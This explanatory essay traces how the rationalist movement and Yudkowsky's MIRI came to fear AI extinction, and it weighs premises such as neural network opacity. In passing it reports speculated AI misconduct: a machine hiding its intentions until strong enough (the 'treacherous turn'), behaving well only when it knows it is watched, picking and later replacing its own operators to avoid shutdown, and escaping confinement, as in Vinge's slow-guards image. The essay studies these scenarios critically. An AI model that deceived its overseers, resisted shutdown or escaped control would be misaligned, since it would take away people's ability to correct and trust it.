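# The Rationalist Origins of the Fear of AI Extinction, and Whether Its Premises Hold

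## Who are the rationalists, and what do they fear from AI?

The rationalist community is a loose movement that has grown since the late 2000s around a few websites, mainly the forum LessWrong and Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, now called Astral Codex Ten. It has no connection with the rationalism of Descartes. Many members live in the San Francisco Bay Area. They came together because they wanted to reason better, and many now think that artificial intelligence may kill everyone.

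The team that runs LessWrong uses a working definition of rationality in which you are more rational the more your reasoning leads you to accurate beliefs, and so to decisions that serve your goals. In practice this involves a lot of probability, and the forum's favourite tool is Bayes' theorem, a rule for how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Suppose 1 person in 100 has a disease, and a test catches 90% of the sick but also gives a false alarm for 10% of the healthy. Of 1,000 people, 10 are sick, and 9 of them test positive. So do 99 of the 990 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 9 in 108, or 1 in 12, chance of being sick. Most people guess far higher because they forget how rare the disease is.

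Psychologists call a predictable error of this sort a cognitive bias, and rationalists study biases in the hope of catching their own, though they don't always manage it. The organiser of LessWrong's 2024 survey asked half the respondents how likely certain tariffs were and how likely certain government cuts were, and asked the other half how likely it was that both would happen. Two events can never be more likely together than either is alone. But the average answer was 25.9% for both and 23.1% for the cuts alone, a gap small enough to be chance.

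It is hard to say who counts as a rationalist. Only 279 people answered that survey, and fewer than half of them called themselves members of the LessWrong community without qualification; another 42% chose "sorta". About a quarter identified fully with effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with given resources, which also funds much AI safety work. About 43% did not identify with it at all. Nearly half said they had no part in the community that works on AI alignment, so a person can be a rationalist and have little to do with AI. Alexander's *ACX Survey Results 2025* covers a larger group, about 6,000 readers of Astral Codex Ten. In *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, Screwtape (2025), the pseudonymous organiser of the LessWrong surveys, treats either readership as a reasonable approximation of the community.

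### What the fear is

A chart in Screwtape's comparison of Alexander's readers with the American public makes the rationalists look less worried about AI than everyone else because the two surveys asked different questions. The national survey asked about AI taking over people's jobs, while Alexander's asked about existential risk.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its usual definition in 2002, as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed half the world's people would not count if the survivors could rebuild. A future in which people permanently lost control of their affairs could count even if everyone survived.

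The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, helped create, states the fear most bluntly. MIRI's *The Problem* says that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods and understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction." MIRI's research leaders put the chance above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. MIRI grants that safer ways of building such a system probably exist in principle.

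Others who share the worry give very different numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural network research, has suggested that governments work with a figure of 10% within 20 years, and in 2024 he put the risk above 50%. MIRI quotes both. All these figures are personal judgments expressed as probabilities, a practice typical of rationalists. Nobody calculated them from data, as an insurer calculates the risk of a house fire, so their numerical form is not evidence that they are right.

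The worry has spread well beyond the movement. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, two more of the most cited scientists in the field. A 2025 open letter from another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed the letter, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from left and right. People could sign either text without accepting MIRI's 90% estimate or its reasons.

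Much of the argument depends on what "superintelligence" means. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a paper from the late 1990s, Bostrom defined it as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people "in practically every field", and he counted social skills and wisdom as well as scientific work. A program that excels only at chess does not qualify. Even a superintelligence could do no better than draw at noughts and crosses against a careful player. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* sets a higher bar, an AI that can substantially surpass humanity at every strategically relevant activity, such as economics, science and war. A machine that outthinks every individual physicist or general might meet Bostrom's definition but not MIRI's, because it could still lose to all of them working together.

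Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. MIRI divides it into two problems. Outer alignment means choosing the right goal, one that would still be safe if a very capable system pursued it to the limit. Inner alignment means getting a chosen goal, even a flawed one, into the system. A system that faithfully pursued a badly chosen goal could do harm, like the genie in old stories who grants exactly what you asked for. MIRI's researchers consider that danger some way off, because developers do not yet know how to give a system the goal they choose.

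### What is inside a neural network

Putting a goal into a modern AI system is difficult because people do not write the important part of it. Today's chatbots run on neural networks, which are very long calculations that repeat one simple step. At each step, a unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the total on, usually after a small adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. A chatbot's network takes in text as numbers and produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word.

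A network small enough to check by hand illustrates the difficulty. It has two inputs, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and two units, A and B. Unit A multiplies the first input by 1 and the second by −1. Unit B multiplies the first input by −1 and the second by 1. Both units replace a negative total with 0, and the network's output is A plus B. Its full list of weights is 1, −1, −1, 1.

That is everything the network contains, and most people who read the list could not say what the network does. The way to find out is to try it:

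| First input | Second input | Unit A | Unit B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. Two switches at the top and bottom of a staircase control the same lamp by this rule. No single weight stands for "differ". Changing only the second weight from −1 to 0 makes the rule "at least one switch is on". Because each weight's contribution depends on the others, inspecting the weights one at a time will not reveal the rule.

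Someone with practice could decode four weights at a glance, and a table of every possible input took only four lines. Neither method is practical for a large network. A network with 100 on/off inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ possible input combinations, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights, and the largest have trillions. MIRI's briefing calls such models black boxes because anyone can observe the input and output, but looking inside reveals only "trillions of numbers". A person who read one weight a second would need about 32,000 years to read a trillion, and would still not know what the model does with them.

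Nobody could choose that many numbers by hand, so they are set by a procedure called training. Suppose the second weight in the little network had started at −0.5. With both switches on, unit A and the whole network would each give 0.5, but the right answer is 0. Lowering the weight to −0.6 cuts the error to 0.4, so the training program lowers it slightly. The program calculates a small correction like this for every weight at once, then repeats the process with the next example, millions or billions of times. For a language model, the examples come from an enormous body of text, and the task is to predict what comes next. Later rounds of training reinforce the kinds of answer the developers prefer.

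Developers supply the examples, the measure of error and the method of correction, but not the rule the system learns. In a television interview that MIRI quotes, the interviewer objected that people had designed these systems, and Hinton replied that people had designed only the learning algorithm, which he likened to designing the principle of evolution. MIRI describes such systems as "grown". They are usually called opaque, meaning that their makers cannot explain their inner workings. Interpretability research tries to reduce this opacity, and it has recovered some pieces of what large networks compute.

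### Two premises

The fear rests on the claims that AI systems are becoming smarter than humans and that humans understand them less and less. Either trend alone would be much less alarming, because people could inspect and correct a smart machine they understood, and a weak machine could do only limited harm even if nobody understood it.

On intelligence, MIRI mainly argues that nothing special happens at the human level to make progress stop there. Its researchers point to the board game Go, in which, by their account, programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. One of those programs, AlphaGo Zero, started with no record of human games and surpassed every human player after three days. They add that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that the width of the human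 birth canal limited how large a brain evolution could produce, whereas a company that wants ten times the computing power can often just connect ten times as many chips. An AI that could improve AI might also set off a rapid series of further improvements, known as an intelligence explosion.

The hardware comparisons make a permanent halt at the human level look unlikely, but we can't tell from them how soon machines will pass that level, or whether they will pass it in everything. Go is also a favorable case for machines, because its fixed rules and undisputed winner let AlphaGo Zero learn from millions of games against itself. Very little in science or politics works like that. MIRI itself expects weaker systems to show a strange mixture of subhuman and superhuman skills, which makes it hard to measure whether they are "smarter than humans."

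MIRI mostly claims that developers do not understand the systems they are selling. The stronger claim is that they understand them "less and less." This could be true even as research advances, if the systems grow more complicated faster than anyone can explain them. It could also be false even if developers understand very little today. MIRI acknowledges some real progress in interpretability, so the pace of that progress relative to the systems' growing complexity matters to its case.

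"Machine understanding" can mean people's understanding of machines or the understanding, if any, that machines have of the world. The premise concerns the first meaning. Some critics argue instead that a language model shuffles words without grasping what any of them mean, and that talk of its surpassing human minds is therefore confused. That objection bears on the claim about intelligence but not on opacity, since the four-weight network certainly understands nothing about staircases and its weights are still hard to read.

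### Three things that "we do not understand it" can mean

MIRI's researchers say that engineers cannot explain why a model makes a given choice, and that they have little ability to predict how a new system will behave, shape its goals, or notice early signs that something has gone wrong. These are separate complaints about a system's mechanism, its behaviour, and its aim.

Understanding the mechanism means being able to explain how the weights produce the output. For the staircase network, this takes a minute's thought. Unit A responds only when the first switch is on and the second is off, unit B responds only in the opposite case, and adding them covers both ways the switches can differ. Nobody has anything close to a complete explanation of this kind, covering what each part is for, for a large model.

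Understanding the system's behaviour means being able to predict what it will do, including in situations nobody has tried. (Running the model shows what it does with one particular input, but only after the fact.) It is possible to predict behaviour without understanding the mechanism. Anyone who had the table above could predict the staircase network perfectly without seeing its weights, and people predict their friends fairly well while knowing almost nothing about their neurons. Knowing the mechanism doesn't guarantee good predictions either. Meteorologists know the physics of the atmosphere very well but can't say whether it will rain on a given afternoon two months from now.

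A system's aim is the outcome its behaviour works towards, and having one need not involve desires or feelings. MIRI calls behaviour goal-oriented when a system persistently changes the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome, and gives the chess program Stockfish as an example. An opponent who could predict each of Stockfish's moves would play as well as it does. Nobody can, but every opponent knows the program is playing to win.

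The reverse case worries MIRI more. An employee may behave impeccably for years, but always with a supervisor in the room. His record is strong evidence of how he will behave under supervision, but much weaker evidence of what he would do with the keys to the safe and nobody watching, because an honest man and a patient thief would have left the same record. MIRI's researchers argue that tests of AI systems share this weakness. They compare these tests to judging whether a person would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are looking. We need evidence to know how far the comparison holds for actual models, but the logical point seems right to the extent that a system can tell a test from real use.

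The fear of extinction depends more directly on ignorance of a system's aims than on the other two kinds of ignorance. People could tolerate a mechanism that nobody can explain, as they do with many medicines, if they could be sure what the system was working towards. Explaining the mechanism looks like a promising way to become sure, and much interpretability research is done in that hope, but MIRI's researchers are doubtful. They don't expect a superintelligence to have separate "badness" circuits that a developer could find and watch, because they think the same machinery would make it both useful and dangerous. They remark that what looks like power-seeking in one setting would pass for "good hustle" in another.

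## How did a movement for better reasoning come to be about AI?

The interest in AI came before the movement. Eliezer Yudkowsky decided in 1996 to spend his life creating a superintelligence. He co-founded an institute for that purpose in 2000, but in 2002 he concluded that his plan would have ended in disaster. The rationalist movement formed around essays on reasoning that he began in 2006. He wrote them partly because he had failed to get people to follow his argument about AI, which others had made before he was born.

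### Good and Vinge

I. J. Good was a British statistician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In a 1965 paper, he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century. He wrote that people would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

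That proviso is the only warning in the passage, and Good's paper opens in a different spirit: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." But Good did see the danger, and *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) collects his other remarks on it. (lukeprog is Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI.) In 1959 Good wrote that an explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1970 he explained why nobody should count on being able to switch the machine off. It could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots.

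Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, quoted the 1965 passage at a NASA symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival the Singularity because he thought human predictions would break down at that point. He complained that Good had not followed the idea to its most disturbing consequences, and argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

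Vinge also argued that nobody could prevent the Singularity or contain it. Every advance in automation gives its owner an edge in business or war, so a country that banned such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first. To explain why confinement would fail, he asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly. A prisoner could spend a year planning an escape in what would be about half a minute for the guards. Strict built-in rules would make the machine less capable, and competitors would build one without them. Vinge considered human extinction possible and suspected there were worse outcomes.

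He was much less clear about what anyone should do. He suggested working on ways to amplify human intelligence with computers, which he thought would be easier than pure AI, but he admitted that the right way to influence the outcome might not be obvious. A reader who accepted that the Singularity was coming anyway might try to delay it out of fear or bring it sooner out of hope.

### A plan to get there first

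Yudkowsky read Vinge with hope. He first found Vinge's work in a library copy of *True Names*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled reading one sentence and thinking "Yes, he's right", and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

In November 1996, when he was 17, Yudkowsky (1996) used the Extropians mailing list to announce an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". He described it as an attempt to emphasize how incomprehensible smarter-than-human beings would be. It also offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The Extropians, whose list had started in 1991, hoped to use technology to escape ageing, death and most other limits on human life. According to lukeprog, many ideas that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others later published appeared there first. When the economist Robin Hanson objected that each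 step up in intelligence might be harder than the last, Yudkowsky answered with a calculation in which computing power became infinite within four years.

Yudkowsky hurried towards something incomprehensible because he assumed that a much smarter mind would also be much better morally. He describes how this felt in *My Childhood Death Spiral*, one of a series of 2008 essays looking back on these years. He had worked out his own moral code by thinking hard, and he saw that nobody could explain the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee. So he thought people who told him that intelligence had nothing to do with being good were in denial, and he concluded that superintelligence must bring "supermorality".

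By 1997 he had turned this hunch into an argument, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Suppose life has no meaning, so that every outcome is worth zero. Then it makes no difference what anyone does. If *p* is the probability that life does have a meaning, and *D* is the advantage of building a superintelligence in that case, then the expected advantage of building one is

*p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × *D*.

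So the meaningless case can be ignored, and all that matters is whether *D* is positive. Yudkowsky was sure that it was, because humans had argued about the meaning of life for thousands of years without settling it and needed something smarter to find the answer. If anyone objected that the machine might wipe out humanity, he replied that either this was the right thing to do, or nothing was right and the objector had no grounds for complaint.

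The algebra is fine, but the case for *D* is flawed because Yudkowsky assumed that whatever is truly right would move any mind that understood it. A machine might understand what people mean by "right" and not care, much as someone can learn the rules of chess and have no wish to play. It would then do something other than what is right, and people would have good reason to complain. Yudkowsky later noticed that he had also mistakenly thought of value as a substance that a meaningless universe would lack. The values cancel in the same way if every outcome is worth 100, because only the differences between outcomes can guide a choice.

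In the 1998 post, Yudkowsky was still sure that superhuman minds would be ethical, but he was no longer sure that this would stop them "taking us apart for spare atoms". He wrote that he could accept the painful death of the entire human race, since humanity would die out sooner or later anyway, and that his dedication would hardly change as the probabilities of such things varied between 0% and 90%. His later account in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* makes it sound as though he had never thought AI dangerous. There he says that his early attitudes rested on the assumption that any movement towards superintelligence was "a pure good without a hint of danger."

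So by 1998 Yudkowsky already believed that a superintelligence might kill everyone, but he still believed that it would be right to do so. The posts are better evidence here than the recollections, as he more or less concedes. He says that he doesn't trust his memory of the period and asks not to be made to read his old writings, because it is too painful.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed building a superintelligence by starting with a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a human at first but able to redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he expected nanotechnology, the engineering of machines at the scale of molecules, to be the most likely way for humanity to be wiped out. He wanted a superintelligence in place before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology.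 Volunteers would write the core of the program in the open, as others had written Linux, and an industry would grow up around it. If American laws became too inconvenient, the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

The plan called for a nonprofit to pay for all this, and in July 2000 Yudkowsky and his first backers set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They soon dropped the idea of open development in favour of a small private team. The institute originally aimed to build a superintelligence within ten years, but it now expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments act.

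### The change of mind

Yudkowsky's doubts began that same year with a seemingly minor question. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls wondering whether some people might want an AI to do particular things, "such as not kill them, even if life is meaningless". One of them would surely be Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Institute. Atkins was helping out of altruism, and Yudkowsky felt he owed him honesty about what he was funding. So he started to work out how programmers could deliberately give a machine a morality, as a backup in case it did not discover one for itself.

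He called a machine with such a morality a Friendly AI, and for some time he treated it as a contingency plan for an unlikely event. His main plan assumed that a superintelligence would find out what is right and do it, so nobody would have to specify a morality. For the contingency plan, he had to think about what would go into the code, and once he tried to specify it, he got better at noticing how a specification could go wrong.

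By his own account, Yudkowsky still planned in 2001 to start programming as soon as the Institute had enough money. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) dates his change of mind to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw what they would really have done. He had admitted for years that the project might fail, but he hadn't acted as if the danger were real. Now he understood that a person could follow all the rules of science, have excellent arguments for taking a risk, and still die from it. He decided that he wasn't ready to write code and had to say so, although he expected other AI researchers to think much less of him for it. He writes that his "training as a rationalist" began then.

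Two of those researchers replied underneath. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, thought it risky to solve friendliness first and build a powerful AI afterwards. He wrote that someone who worked on safety without a concrete design would probably miss important things, and would take so long that another group would get there first. Yudkowsky answered that designing an AI and making it friendly were the same job, because making it friendly means ruling out most possible designs. He added that he had already found basic problems that the people in a hurry did not understand and that looked to him like "automatic killers". Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, said that trying to understand a problem before building anything was ordinary theoretical research, which plenty of academics did. Legg's objection seems to me the strongest of these, and Yudkowsky's reply doesn't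 fully meet it, because a careful group can still lose a race to a careless one even if safety and design are a single problem.

Yudkowsky argued these questions out on SL4, a new mailing list he had split off from the Extropians. He held that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they know, and SL4, short for "shock level 4", was for those who could discuss the most shocking level. An early member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that a main topic was whether AI would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous, and the member eventually agreed. The member wrote this memoir some twenty years later and admits to being hazy about the timeline. Yudkowsky says that he still thought of Friendly AI as a mere precaution in 2001, so he probably made the case for danger in the list's later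 years.

The line about his "training as a rationalist" could also mislead, because Yudkowsky had called himself a rationalist well before 2002. He meant a "Traditional Rationalist", someone who sees science as a way to settle arguments between people who have taken positions. He later added probability theory and the psychology of bias, in particular people's habit of asking "Am I allowed to believe this?" about conclusions they like and "Am I forced to?" about those they don't. His interest in good reasoning was therefore at least as old as his interest in AI, but he came to the version LessWrong teaches later, through a mistake about AI.

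### From a mailing list to a movement

According to the memoir, the small community around SL4 then stopped making progress. Many members believed that AI would be dangerous, but they did not reason well enough to do anything useful about it. Yudkowsky grew so frustrated with the memoir's author, who could not manage some basic Bayesian reasoning, that he wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem.

In November 2006 Yudkowsky and Hanson began to write on a group blog called Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky later explained that he had spent years trying, with little success, to get people involved in AI, and had realised that he must teach them the basics before they could follow the advanced arguments. *Scope Insensitivity*, an early essay on one of these basics, describes a study that asked three groups of people how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The groups were told of 2,000,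 20,000 and 200,000 birds, and offered on average $80, $78 and $88 respectively. People who respond to numbers in this way will not give a threat to billions of lives much more weight than a threat to thousands.

He also had more personal reasons. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he calls his posts the letter he wishes he could have written to himself. In *My Best and Worst Mistake* he says that he had become a good reasoner largely by luck and wanted to leave a trail for others. Much of what he wrote has no connection with AI. One post summarized in LessWrong's *Less Wrong/2008 Articles/Summaries* is about why voters support politicians when they have more in common with the other party's voters.

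Yudkowsky posted almost daily until 2009, writing hundreds of essays that readers call the Sequences. That year he moved them to a new site, LessWrong, where anyone could post. For the first couple of months, users were asked not to discuss AI or the Singularity, so that a community interested in rationality could form before his favourite subject dominated discussion.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, followed in 2012. Its staff ran multi-day workshops where people practised techniques such as tying a new habit to a specific cue. One of its founders, Anna Salamon, had worked at the Singularity Institute, which by then had reversed its purpose. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. In October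 2013 Yudkowsky discussed the Institute's plans with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, among others. According to *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record of the meeting on the website of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he wanted the Institute to get people working on the theoretical problems of Friendly AI and to leave growing the community to CFAR as far as possible. In 2016 CFAR announced that it would now teach rationality mainly to reduce existential risk, above all from AI.

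Yudkowsky meant the rationality writing to win people over on AI, and he thought it worked. He said the Institute grew faster and attracted more interesting people after he started explaining the basics. But learning the lessons didn't commit a reader to his conclusion about AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had been reading Overcoming Bias for two years when he wrote *The Singularity Is Far*, which explains why he had not chosen to spend his life worrying about the Singularity. His main reason was that there were vastly easier questions to answer first, which was also why he didn't work full time on the most famous open problem in his own field.

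### What the essays taught

Several of the best-known essays each teach a general habit of thought that Yudkowsky had needed in 1997 and lacked.

In *Fake Explanations* (2007), a physics teacher shows students a metal plate next to a hot radiator. The side near the radiator is cool and the far side is warm, and the teacher asks why. Some students suggest air currents, others a strange metal. The teacher had turned the plate round just before they came in. The students' mistake was to offer words such as "convection", which they could have used just as readily if the near side had been warm. An explanation that would fit any result doesn't explain the one that occurred, and someone who has only that kind should admit to being confused.

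Yudkowsky had treated "intelligence" as such a word. In *My Best and Worst Mistake* he says that in 1996 he would have been reluctant to define it, because he had seen researchers define it as something easy, such as logical reasoning, build a program that did it, and announce that they had created intelligence. But in December 1996 he told the Extropians that he had a "technical definition" of smartness, which began by calling it "the measure of what you see as obvious". The definition was loose, and he still used "intelligence" to cover whatever he admired, including morality. He treated morality the same way, guessing that it might depend on undiscovered physics.

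In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky concludes that you cannot make clever plans around something you don't understand, because any black box could contain a trap and the only way to know is to look inside. This applies directly to the worry about opaque machines. As a general rule it is far too strict, because doctors who prescribe a medicine that nobody can explain still learn from the cases that go badly. It makes more sense when a single failure would leave no chance to learn, as Yudkowsky thought was true of superintelligence.

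In *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008), Yudkowsky describes the habit of expecting other minds, and even mindless processes, to solve a problem as we would. Some biologists once believed that animals breed less when food is short, for the good of the group. In the 1970s Michael Wade tested a version of this idea by repeatedly breeding flour beetles from the groups with the smallest populations, which should have favoured restraint. Instead, the beetles took to eating eggs and larvae. Yudkowsky argues that the biologists had in effect asked how they themselves would limit the population, so they never considered cannibalism, though natural selection could produce it. He thought people made the same mistake when they imagined how an AI would carry out an instruction, because they considered only the methods a decent person would think of.

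The beetle example shows convincingly that a process can hit a target in a way its observers did not foresee, but not how often an AI would do so. That depends on how closely the AI's way of searching for solutions resembles ours, and a machine could be much more like us than natural selection is.

*Magical Categories* (2008) discusses a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. He suggested that programmers first teach simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that would not mistake smiley faces for human happiness.

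They were partly arguing about different questions. Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could tell a happy person from a molecular smiley. Yudkowsky argued that it might still pursue the smileys. The examples used to teach it about happiness would contain no molecular smileys, so they would fit "make people happy" and "make things shaped like smiles" equally well. Adding examples rules out only the alternatives somebody has thought of. People reject the smileys without effort because they care about many other things, such as freedom, friendship and not being deceived, and none of these appears in a photograph of a smile. A simple word like "happiness" may therefore stand in for a very long list of things people care about.

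In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky considers skipping the list and simply telling the machine, "Do what I want." But a powerful machine could obey by changing what you want into something easier to provide.

### How much of it was new

The basic fear mostly predates the rationalist movement. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler wrote that people were creating their own successors and should destroy every machine. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if we use a machine we cannot easily interfere with, we had better be sure that the purpose we give it is the one we really want.

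Many of the finer points were old as well. In his timeline, lukeprog credits Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) with the problem of the badly specified goal. Its robots, ordered to guard people from harm, interfere with every part of human life and lobotomise anyone who resists. Even the young Yudkowsky's reasons for hurrying had precedents. Good suggested in 1982 that one approach to machine ethics might be to build the ultraintelligent machine first and ask it to solve the philosophical problems. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that although intelligent machines threatened humanity's existence, humanity had little choice but to rush towards them, because a capable enough culture could survive viruses and asteroids.

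The timeline may make these forerunners look a little more advanced than they were. lukeprog was looking for early versions of ideas he already held, and he labels them in the terms of his own day. For example, he credits Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1* with the "treacherous turn", a later term for an AI that hides its intentions until it is strong enough to act on them. The program in the novel fakes its own death, but that plot is not an argument that real programs would deceive people. Good, Turing and Wiener did make arguments, however, and all three made them before Yudkowsky was born.

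Even in the internet age, the rationalists were not the first to raise the alarm. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might lead to human extinction and proposed that people give up the most dangerous research. Three months later, Yudkowsky and his backers founded the Singularity Institute to speed up one of those technologies. A year after that, he was still repeating the standard arguments against giving up research.

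Yudkowsky mostly contributed persistence and detail. Good and Wiener had seen that a machine's purpose mattered, then moved on to other work. Yudkowsky worked on the problem full-time and tried to explain what would go wrong with one proposed purpose after another. He also argued thoroughly against the idea that a very intelligent machine would be good of its own accord, which he had once believed himself. Through the Sequences, he became the first writer to give the problem a large group of readers with a shared vocabulary and a habit of taking strange arguments seriously.

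In 1970, Good proposed an association to consider what ultraintelligent machines would mean, and he hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. The Singularity Institute eventually took on that work, but it opened in 2000, and its founder at first intended to build an ultraintelligent machine.

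## Why did the early writers expect machine minds to be hard to understand?

Yudkowsky gave his fullest early account of the danger in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. Yudkowsky (2006) began the draft by saying that by far the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it." He wrote that few people would knowingly push a button that would cause a global catastrophe, but somebody might push it if they were confident that it did something else.

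He was thinking of AI researchers who would pile one working algorithm on another until the whole thing became intelligent, without deeply understanding how it worked, and then trust it to be friendly. Some early researchers had expected neural networks to become intelligent in much the same way, and he thought their hopes were closer to alchemy than to civil engineering. He added that ignorance would not be deadly as long as the researchers knew they were ignorant.

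The early writers had several reasons to expect developers to misjudge the AI systems they built. Our intuitions about minds come from dealing with other people, nobody can foresee the moves of a cleverer player, and a system that learns from examples may learn the wrong lesson. These arguments are independent of one another, and only the one about learning depends on nobody being able to read the system's inner workings.

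### Minds unlike ours

People understand one another largely by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because human brains are so similar. Yudkowsky borrowed an argument from evolutionary psychology for why they have to be. Suppose an adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each of them. The chance that one individual has all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so the complete adaptation almost never appears. Each gene is useful only once the others are already common. Complicated machinery, including the brain's, therefore ends up nearly the same in every member of a species, just as robins all have wings even though some have smoother feathers than others.

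An AI would not share this ancestry. Yudkowsky pictured a huge map of possible minds, with all of humanity in a tiny circle inside a slightly larger one for all biological life. He wrote that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. Asking "What would I do?" is therefore a poor way to predict what an AI will do.

People seem to imagine nonhuman minds with human limits even when they know better. Yudkowsky cites a 1996 study by Barrett and Keil, whose subjects firmly believed that God could be in many places and attend to many things at once. But when they retold stories about God, they described him as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, which had sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth, and made the same mistake, though less often.

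Clever reasoning can also bring the error back. Old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress, though a giant insect would surely prefer other giant insects. The illustrator might argue that the insect will notice how much softer human skin is and re-engineer itself to like it. But an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want to like soft skin.

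Yudkowsky held fears about AI to the same standard as hopes. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, because nobody has shown that it would want to bake them. He called the mistake of assuming an AI will do something because it could the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. One of his examples was the argument that we should not build an AI because it could wipe out humanity. Someone who fears extinction also needs an argument about what the AI would try to do.

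The weak point in this argument is that the size of the space of possible minds is little guide to which minds engineers will build. When a later version of the chapter appeared in a 2012 collection, the philosopher Colin Allen pointed out in a published reply that engineers modify designs they have inherited rather than starting from a random point in that space. Dario Amodei, then a young biophysicist, suggested in 2013 that AI designs might evolve without ever moving far from the cluster of human minds, though Yudkowsky was very sceptical.

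People can also come to understand a strange process well. Natural selection is nothing like a human mind, as the flour beetles showed. But Yudkowsky says that biologists began to stop treating it like one in the late 1960s, and he recommends studying evolutionary biology, preferably with the mathematics, as training against the habit. So the argument is a good reason to distrust intuition about machines, but it is rather weak evidence that they will remain hard to understand once people study them.

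### Moves that nobody can predict

Vinge had expected human predictions to break down once there were minds greater than ours. The chess program Stockfish is a small example, since anyone who could predict its every move would play as well as it does. Yudkowsky's chapter argues that a programmer who wants a chess program to play better than he does can't choose its moves himself, because it would then play only as well as he does. He has to write a search for winning moves instead, so he can't know in advance which ones it will find.

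Yudkowsky still thinks some prediction is possible. He describes being driven to the airport by a friend in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport. He would predict the same thing if the friend lived in another part of the city and every turn were different. Yudkowsky calls anything that steers the future in this way an "optimization process", and the outcome it steers towards its target.

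The passenger can make his prediction only because he knows where his friend means to take him. If he were wrong about that, he couldn't tell from the unfamiliar turns until late in the journey. When people can't predict a system's individual moves, they have to rely much more on knowing its goal.

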